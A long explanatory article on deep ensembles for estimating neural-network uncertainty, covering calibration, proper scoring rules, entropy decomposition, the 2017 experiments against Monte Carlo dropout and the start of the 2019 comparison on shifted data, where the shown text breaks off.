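# Deep ensembles: estimating a neural network's uncertainty by training several, and why language models made this hard

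## Predicted probabilities, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that learn the same task separately, each with a different random seed. The seed is a number that determines a network's initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of its training data. The user averages the members' predictions. The average is usually better than a single member's prediction, and disagreement among the members on part of the task is a sign that they have not learned that part.

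Researchers were averaging neural networks by 1990 to gain accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016; formally published in 2017) proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty. They noted that neural networks had become accurate but still gave overconfident predictions. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" of the field. Most of the evidence for that judgment comes from networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, and models that write text are a harder case.

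### Calibration

The last layer of an image classifier with ten classes produces ten raw scores. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all ten exponentials. This gives ten positive numbers that add up to one, which form a probability distribution over the classes. The largest of them is the network's confidence. When the target is a quantity, such as a price, the network can output a mean and a variance instead.

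Calibration is the agreement between such probabilities and what happens. If a network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it. No test set holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this directly, so one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many of the $n$ predictions fall in each bin:

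$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's confidence matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They also found a fix that takes little compute, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. This softens or sharpens the probabilities without changing which class comes first. However, Gillis and Trappenberg cite *Revisiting the Calibration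 of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), by Minderer and colleagues, for the finding that later designs are often better calibrated even without a fix.

Uninformative forecasts can also have a low ECE. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be wet. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give this as the reason not to rely on ECE alone. A better score would also improve when the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

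### Log loss, the Brier score and honest probabilities

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5, and 6.9 for 0.001. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the classes, where the outcome is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. Lower values are better for both measures.

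Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. The table compares four forecasts for an event with a true chance of 0.7. The last column scores them by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which looks just as reasonable.

| Stated probability | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
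|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under plain distance, exaggeration pays: the best forecast is 1.0, and a network trained on that score would learn to overstate. Under the other two, 0.7 wins. For log loss the reason is an identity. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the forecast,

$$\text{expected log loss} = H(p) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

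Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the true distribution $p$, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, which does not depend on the forecast. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ lies from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. For the forecast of 0.9 in the table, it is 0.154, which is the extra expected loss from overstating the probability.

Ovadia and colleagues note that log loss can put too much weight on very small probabilities, whereas the Brier score is barely affected by errors about rare events. Classifiers are usually trained on log loss, yet they still came out overconfident because a proper score favours the true probabilities on average over fresh data, while training minimises it on a fixed set of examples. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence.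 Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, where late in training test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on unseen images got worse.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even with perfect knowledge of the task. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, the kind that comes from what a model has not learned.

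The difference matters when deciding whether to pay experts to label more examples, because more labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, add that aleatoric uncertainty alone is not enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs, those of a kind absent from the training data. A single ordinary network gives only one distribution per input, so a probability of 0.5 could reflect either kind of uncertainty, as in the examples of the coin and the Swahili word.

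The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added, in which case the uncertainty that looked aleatoric was removable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the labels hold only relative to a fixed set of inputs, outputs and candidate models.

Kendall and Gal gave the definition that later papers repeat most, that epistemic uncertainty is what can be "explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. An input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden fair coin has already landed. At input 0 the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At input 1 the label is whatever the coin shows. All the training data are at input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1. A million more examples at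 0 would leave the odds at fifty-fifty, while a single example at 1 would reveal the label. The uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, but more of the same data can never remove it. Reducibility can still distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty if "data" includes examples from new inputs. That reading suits distribution shift, where a model in use meets data unlike its training data, and more examples of the familiar kind may not reduce its uncertainty.

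### Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout

Comparing several plausible networks might show epistemic uncertainty that one trained network cannot. A Bayesian neural network is the textbook way to get them. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights, and uses the training data to turn this into a posterior, which favours the settings that explain the data well. The prediction is an average over every setting, weighted by the posterior. The plausible settings give similar outputs where the data constrain the function tightly, and more varied outputs elsewhere. Kendall and Gal explain that nobody computes the posterior exactly because it requires the total probability of the data across all settings of the weights, and for a neural network that sum has no workable formula. Practitioners fit a simpler distribution instead. A common choice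 gives each weight its own bell curve, which doubles the number of values to learn.

When deep ensembles appeared, their main rival was Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times with different units off in each run, then average the outputs and measure how much they vary. They showed that this approximates Bayesian averaging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that interpretation, arguing that a real posterior has to depend on the data and that the dropout rate often does not. They found it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share their weights, which led them to try members with separate weights.

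### Splitting the entropy of a pooled prediction

Bayesian samples, dropout runs and separately trained networks all leave the user with $M$ distributions for one input. Write $p_m$ for member $m$'s distribution and $\bar p$ for their average, the pooled prediction. The standard summary splits the entropy of the pooled prediction in two:

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

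The left side stands for total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which people read as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the disagreement, which they read as epistemic. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here are three ensembles of four members answering a yes/no question:

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
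|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Discrepancies of 0.001 are due to rounding. The pooled prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the three cases look the same from the pooled prediction alone. In the first row, each member predicts 0.5. In the second, the members split into two groups that confidently make opposite predictions.

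Disagreement in this sense is the mutual information between a randomly picked member and an answer drawn from that member's distribution. It measures how much the answer reveals about which member was picked. In the first row the answer reveals nothing, while in the second a "yes" almost certainly came from the first pair. Researchers who use this quantity to choose which examples to label call it BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

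The arithmetic is exact, but reading the two terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a convention. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), by Wimmer and colleagues, questions whether the terms measure these quantities. The third row shows a problem that Gillis and Trappenberg describe. The two groups favour opposite answers, but because each preference is weak, the disagreement is only 0.020.

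A more serious problem is that shared ignorance can also produce the first row. Four networks that never saw a word of Swahili may well all return 0.5 for the Swahili question. Disagreement is then zero and the split counts the whole 0.693 as aleatoric, even though learning Swahili would remove it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that the members' average entropy includes whatever epistemic uncertainty they all share. Young proves a stronger version for networks trained so thoroughly that the training objective determines their predictions. Their disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. For networks that fit a fixed dataset exactly, Young finds the opposite fault, a disagreement that reflects the size of the random initial weights, which the engineer chose. High disagreement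 is better evidence than low disagreement, because members that contradict each other cannot all be right, while members that agree may all be missing the same thing.

### Why the pool beats the average member

The case for averaging does not depend on any of those interpretations. Suppose two members give the true answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. Averaging the two probabilities gives a pooled probability of 0.6, with a loss of 0.511. The spread is the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction, which is 0.144 here.

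With log loss the spread can never be negative. The curve of $-\ln p$ sags between any two of its points, so the loss at the average probability lies on or below the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality):

$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(y)\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} -\ln p_m(y)$$

The pool is guaranteed only to do no worse than its average member. In the example, the first member, at 0.105, does much better than the pool, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be.

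Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, extend the argument to growing ensembles. They show that if the members are interchangeable and the loss is convex in the sense just described, adding a member never raises the expected loss. Log loss and the Brier score are convex, but the error rate is not. For example, with two classes, if three members give the true answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of them are right, but their average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. Mattei and Garreau found the same difference between losses in a Monte Carlo dropout ensemble that distinguished melanomas from benign growths in photographs of skin. Log loss fell steadily as they added dropout runs, but accuracy showed no clear trend, because it rose on the images that the full ensemble classified correctly and fell on the others.

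Spread and disagreement are easy to confuse because both are zero when the members make identical predictions, and they are nearly proportional when the members differ only a little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues distinguish them by the effects of pooling. Compared with the average member, pooling lowers log loss by the spread and raises entropy by the disagreement. In the example, entropy rises by 0.205, from 0.468 to 0.673. Averaging probabilities therefore never makes a prediction more confident than the members are on average, which helps when they are overconfident.

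Disagreement can be computed without knowing the true answer, but the spread depends on which answer is true. If the other answer in the example had been true, the members' probabilities for it would have been 0.1 and 0.7, and the spread would have been 0.413 instead of 0.144. Pooling the members with a geometric mean removes this dependence. For each answer, this mean is the $M$-th root of the product of the members' probabilities, rescaled so that the results sum to one across answers. The spread in the example is then 0.243 whichever answer is true. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), by Wood and colleagues, identifies the geometric mean as the natural average for log loss, because the gain from pooling then equals the members' average divergence from the pool.

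With either average, a member's loss above the unavoidable minimum has two parts. The first is the spread, which pooling removes. The second is the pool's own loss above the minimum, which includes every error the members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call these the visible and invisible parts. If all members give the true answer a probability of 0.2, the spread and the disagreement are both zero, but the pooled loss is 1.609.

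### How a language model predicts text

A language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log loss of the passage is the sum of their log losses.

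Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text by minimising log loss. This stage takes most of the compute. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a narrower task, such as answering questions or rating replies, with far less data. Many fine-tuned models can start from the same pretrained weights, so the members of an ensemble built this way may not be as independent as networks with separate random starts.

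All of this also applies to single tokens. A language model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a 70% probability turn up 70% of the time, and pretrained models are rather well calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 publicly available model checkpoints, log loss on held-out text improved by less than 0.34%. They also note that a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token is fully calibrated, like the "30% every morning" forecast. Such a model lacks the information that the context carries about the next token, and for a calibrated model that missing information is exactly its epistemic uncertainty.

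These ideas fit whole answers less well. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a text has no fixed length and that many wordings can express one meaning. Two ensemble members may assign high probability to different sentences that give the same answer.

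## The 2017 deep ensembles method and its first tests

Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, made neural networks classify more accurately in two steps. They used cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out data) to choose a network's design and settings, then reduced the remaining error with ensembles of similar networks. By 2015 nearly all the top entries in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, were ensembles. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, give the example of GoogLeNet, an ensemble that was five percentage points more accurate than one network of the same design.

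Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept this procedure almost unchanged but instead measured whether the averaged probabilities were well calibrated and whether uncertainty rose on inputs unlike the training data. To their knowledge, nobody had compared ensembles with approximate Bayesian networks in these respects. For regression, which predicts a quantity, they recommended that each network output a variance as well as a mean.

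### Training and averaging the members

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and use a proper scoring rule as its training loss.
2. Give each of $M$ copies of the network its own random initial weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole dataset, shuffled in its own random order. Adversarial training is an optional addition here.
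4. Average the copies' predicted distributions with equal weights:

$$p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y\,|\,x)$$

An ordinary classifier with a softmax output and log loss already satisfies the first step, so a user only has to train it five times. The five runs don't need to communicate, so they can happen at the same time on different machines. The ensemble takes five times the computation and memory of a single network.

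Training an ensemble's members together can make it less accurate than training them separately, even though only their average matters. Lee and colleagues trained four networks together to minimise the loss of their averaged probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 77.1%, about the same as a single network, compared with 80.7% when the four were trained separately. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to a lack of diversity among the members.

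Adversarial training adds a slightly altered copy of each training example. The program computes how the loss would change with each input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, and moves every feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

The step $\epsilon$ is 1% of the feature's range, or 2.55 for a pixel value between 0 and 255. The network then trains on both $x$ and $x'$ with the same label. Other researchers had introduced this technique to protect classifiers from inputs altered to fool them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it to smooth the predictions, so that a tiny change in an image would not cause a large change in the probabilities. Smoothing in every direction would take too long, because an input with $D$ features has $2^D$ combinations of upward and downward steps. A random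 combination might hardly affect the loss.

### Why every member trains on all the data

Older ensemble methods often gave each member a different bootstrap sample, a procedure known as bagging. A bootstrap sample of a dataset with $N$ examples consists of $N$ random draws, with each example going back into the pool after its draw. Some examples therefore appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a particular example appears at least once is

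$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Bigr)^{N} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

Each member thus trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. This is worthwhile for models whose training always arrives at the same solution, as it does when the loss has a single minimum, because only different data can produce different members. Neural networks differ even when trained on identical data because their random starts lead to different solutions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, later studied why random starts work so well.

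Lee and colleagues measured how much bagging lowers accuracy, using ensembles of four networks on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and network | One network | Random starts | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet type | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
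| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Random starts alone gave the best results in every row, and in the last row the bagged ensemble was less accurate than a single network. A second CIFAR-10 experiment tested whether the examples missing from bagged training sets or the duplicates in them caused the loss of accuracy. It used 31,500 distinct examples, 63% of the full set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the missing examples were the cause.

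Lee and colleagues were interested only in accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging also hurt performance in their own experiments. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, still recommends training every network on the full training set, and gives the 63% figure as the reason.

However, members trained on identical data cannot show how much the predictions would have changed with a different dataset. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated how much this omits. They made many versions of each training set by giving the examples random weights, without dropping any, and trained an ensemble on each version. This let them separate the disagreement due to the seeds from the disagreement due to the change of data. The data part was 11% of the size of the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a set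 of news articles and 66% on a set of 900 photographs of skin lesions. Deep ensembles therefore captured most of the disagreement in all four cases, though by a smaller margin on the skin photographs. That dataset was by far the smallest, but the seeds also had less to vary there, because only a two-layer network on top of a large fixed one was trained from a random start.

A regression experiment gives a less favourable result for small datasets. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compares two sets of 50 networks. The networks in the first set share the same training targets, while each network in the second has fresh random noise in its targets. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, the noise caused more of the variation than the random starts did. An ensemble that varies only the seeds would miss the variation from noise and could be overconfident.

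### Predicting a mean and a variance

A regression network usually outputs a single number and trains on squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used a design from the 1990s with two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together define a bell curve. A final function keeps the variance positive. The loss is the negative logarithm of the bell curve's height at the observed value $y$:

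$$-\ln p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{\ln \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises an error more heavily when the variance is small. If the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss, leaving out the constant, is 2.00 for a variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The best variance is 4, the square of the error. Across many similar inputs, the loss is lowest when the network predicts the average squared error, so it learns how noisy the targets are without noise labels.

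The pooled prediction is then an average of $M$ bell curves, which may have several peaks. To compute intervals easily, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bigl(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\bigr) - \mu_*^2$$

If three members predict means of 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the pooled mean is 12. The pooled variance is (101 + 145 + 197)/3 − 144 = 3.67, which equals the average of the members' variances, 1, plus the variance of their means, 2.67. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the usual reading, in which the first part is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. A 95% interval from one member extends 1.96 either side of its mean, while the ensemble's extends 3.75 either side of 12.

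The single curve is a poor substitute when the members' predictions are far apart. With means of 2, 12 and 22, it would assign substantial probability to values around 7 and 17, to which all three members assign very little.

### Twenty points on a cubic curve

The first experiment used 20 training points from the curve $y = x^3$ with noise of standard deviation 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two-output method with the common shortcut of training five ordinary networks on squared error and using the variance of their answers as the uncertainty. The shortcut did worse. Its variance covers only the differences between the estimated means and leaves out the noise in the observations. In the example above it would give 2.67 instead of 3.67, and if all three members predicted 12 it would give zero, although real observations would still vary.

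The same flaw appeared on a real dataset of 515,345 songs, where the task is to predict each song's release year. The shortcut's 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true years. The two-output ensemble's intervals contained close to the stated percentage.

In the cubic experiment, averaging five two-output networks improved on a single one, most of all far from the training points. Monte Carlo dropout can fail in such regions. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted small networks to a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the training data. A Bayesian neural network and a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for curves, both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the uncertainty from dropout stayed nearly constant. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained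 with different seeds, uncertainty rose in those regions, and it matched the Bayesian models even more closely when they removed dropout.

### Ten regression datasets

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran their main regression test on ten public datasets, using a protocol from earlier Bayesian papers. Each network had one hidden layer with 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets, and trained for 40 epochs (passes through the data). Most results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data. The scores for Monte Carlo dropout come from the paper that introduced it. Lower is better in every column. RMSE, the root mean squared error of the predicted mean, measures accuracy but ignores the stated uncertainty. Log loss can be negative here because a narrow bell curve can be higher than 1.

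| Dataset | Log loss, dropout | Log loss, ensemble | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.95 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.63 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.79 | 4.02 | 4.11 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
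| Wine | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Song year | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.85 | 8.89 |

The ensemble had lower log loss than dropout on eight of the ten datasets and higher RMSE on eight, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. On Energy, a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, the ensemble's predicted means were clearly less accurate than dropout's, but its predicted distributions had much lower log loss.

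Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher RMSE to the choice of loss. Training on log loss gives less weight to errors where the predicted variance is large, whereas training on squared error targets RMSE directly. The results in their appendix partly support this. On Energy, five networks trained on squared error reached an RMSE of 1.61, compared with 2.09 for the two-output networks, but on Yacht they did worse, at 2.78 compared with 1.58.

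The appendix also shows that averaging five networks accounts for 0.23 of the 0.61 by which the ensemble beat dropout on Energy, since a single two-output network already had a log loss of 1.61. The remaining 0.38 is the gap between that single network and the dropout baseline, which used one noise level for the whole dataset instead of a variance for each input. Learning the noise mattered more in this test than having an ensemble, as five networks trained on squared error, with the variance of their answers as the uncertainty, scored 9.54, and ten scored 6.70.

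The dropout results were also worse than the method could achieve. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained the dropout networks for 4,000 epochs instead of 40 and tuned their settings. On Energy, RMSE fell from 1.66 to 0.54 and log loss from 1.99 to 1.21, better than the ensemble's 1.38. Tuned dropout also beat the ensemble's log loss on Concrete, 2.93 against 3.06, but the ensemble still had the better log loss on Kin8nm, Naval propulsion, Protein and Yacht. The 2017 comparison was fair in that both methods had 40 epochs, and longer training might have helped the ensemble just as much, but neither paper tested this. The table is therefore weak evidence about which method is better with full training.

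With little data, the ranking depends on the dataset and its size. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained both methods on random samples of 30 to 500 examples, with 50 samples at each size. They scored the predicted distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that reacts less violently than log loss to an occasional terrible prediction. From the results they estimated the probability that dropout was the better method:

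| Dataset | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On Energy, the winner changed between 100 and 200 examples, and on Concrete, 200 examples were too few to determine a winner. On Kin8nm, dropout won at every size, although in 2017 the ensemble had the better log loss on the full dataset of 8,192 examples. The two studies used different networks and scores, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the reversal.

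### Handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet

The evidence from image classification was stronger. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They compared $M$ separately trained networks with $M$ dropout runs through one network. The ensembles had lower error, log loss and Brier score on both datasets, and the MNIST result also held for two other network designs. Both methods made the same number of predictions, but the ensembles needed more training because the dropout runs all used one trained network.

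Adversarial training improved the MNIST results at every ensemble size, and altering the images in random directions helped less. On SVHN, adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. It made little difference to most of the regression scores, but on Naval propulsion it worsened a single network's log loss from −5.65 to −4.08. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not always necessary. Later descriptions of the method usually leave it out. Jain and Bates, for example, define a deep ensemble by its different random seeds alone.

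On ImageNet, the amount of computation required limited the experiment to comparing ensembles of different numbers of Inception networks, without a dropout baseline. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the most probable class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the five most probable. The Brier scores are in thousandths because the calculation divides by the number of classes, which makes them small.

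| Members | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | Log loss | Brier score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 6.1 | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 4.4 | 0.789 | 0.275 |

The second member brought more than half of the total reduction in log loss, and members six to ten together brought about an eighth. Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. For the Brier score, averaging $M$ independent members divides the variance of their predictions by $M$. If $L_1$ is the expected score of one member and $L_\infty$ that of an unlimited ensemble, then

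$$L_M = L_\infty + \frac{L_1 - L_\infty}{M}$$

Two members therefore achieve half of the possible improvement on average, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. The first two Brier scores in the table imply a limit of 0.271. With that limit, the formula predicts 0.280 for five members and 0.276 for ten, almost exactly the measured values. Log loss approximately follows the same rule. The shrinking improvement is a good reason to stop at about five members when each one requires a full training run.

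Some of the fall in log loss may have come from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling can also do for a single network. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Ashukha and colleagues (2020) found that common measures exaggerate the benefit of ensembles unless the comparison controls for calibration, and Rahaman and Thiery (2021) found a smaller advantage when the members were well calibrated. The drop in top-1 error from 22.2% to 19.1% needs a different explanation, because temperature scaling never changes which class a network ranks first.

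### Images from classes absent in training

A digit classifier must divide its probability among the ten digits even when the image shows a letter. Nobody can say what the correct probabilities are for a letter, but the classifier should be much less certain than it is about a real digit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by training networks on MNIST and showing them images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same format. For each image they computed the entropy of the pooled prediction, which is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and 2.30 when all ten are equally likely.

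On digits, both the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout had low entropy, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with the number of members than dropout's did with the number of runs. Dropout still confidently classified many letters as digits, with entropy near zero. The same happened when networks trained on the house numbers in SVHN were tested on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

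Pooling raises entropy whenever the members differ, but the result was useful because entropy rose a lot on unfamiliar images and only a little on familiar ones. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1, and disagreed more on letters that resemble no digit. Their agreement on "I" was an error they all shared, since each had learned that a vertical stroke is a 1.

In a harder test, they trained ImageNet networks only on the dog breeds and then showed them photographs of other things. Entropy on the unfamiliar photographs again rose with the size of the ensemble, although there was no comparison with dropout. The results of all three tests are histograms of entropy and confidence, which show the direction of the effect clearly but not the share of unfamiliar images that a fixed threshold would catch. The tests also cover only inputs from entirely different classes.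 Ovadia and colleagues later examined gradual changes to familiar images.

The last experiment tested how well confidence works for deciding which predictions a system should accept and which it should pass to a person. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed the MNIST digits with the NotMNIST letters, kept only the predictions whose confidence was above a threshold, and computed their accuracy. Every prediction for a letter counts as wrong. If 1,000 predictions pass a threshold of 0.9 and 200 of them are for letters, accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Raising the threshold should increase accuracy by removing the letters first. With dropout, accuracy remained low even at high thresholds because many letters received confident predictions. Deep ensembles were much more accurate at those thresholds, which makes them the safer choice for such a system.

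### The claim that the method is not Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a "non-Bayesian" alternative. The method has no prior over the weights and does not try to compute a posterior. They considered this an advantage because a Bayesian network's uncertainty estimates depend on how well the posterior is approximated and whether the prior is appropriate, and people often choose priors for convenience.

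They also distinguished ensembling from Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is correct and weights each by how well it explains the data. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to the best candidate. An ensemble keeps equal weights however much data there is. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.5, and the only two candidates predict 0.4 and 0.7. With enough data, the Bayesian average settles on 0.4, the closer of the two. The equal average is 0.55, which is closer to the truth than either candidate. This advantage depends on the candidates' errors lying on opposite sides of the truth. If the true probability were 0.4, the Bayesian average would be right, while the equal average would still be 0.55.

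*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) notes that others soon gave the method a Bayesian interpretation. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that separately trained networks approximate a Bayesian average over several very different solutions. That same year, Pearce and colleagues brought the method closer to Bayesian inference by training each network so that its weights stay near their own random draw from a prior.

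## The 2019 comparison of methods on shifted data

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples used to set the temperature come from the same distribution as the data the network will later be used on, but in practice that distribution often drifts. An online service's data, for example, changes with the time of day and the season. A network can therefore be well calibrated on held-out examples and still be overconfident in use. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues, who included Lakshminarayanan, published what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data.

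Every method loses accuracy as the data shift, and Ovadia and colleagues wanted to know whether confidence falls too. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, a user can still rely on a network whose average confidence also drops to 60%.

### Seven methods and 80 distortions

The comparison covered these methods:

- a single ordinary network
- a single network with temperature scaling
- Monte Carlo dropout
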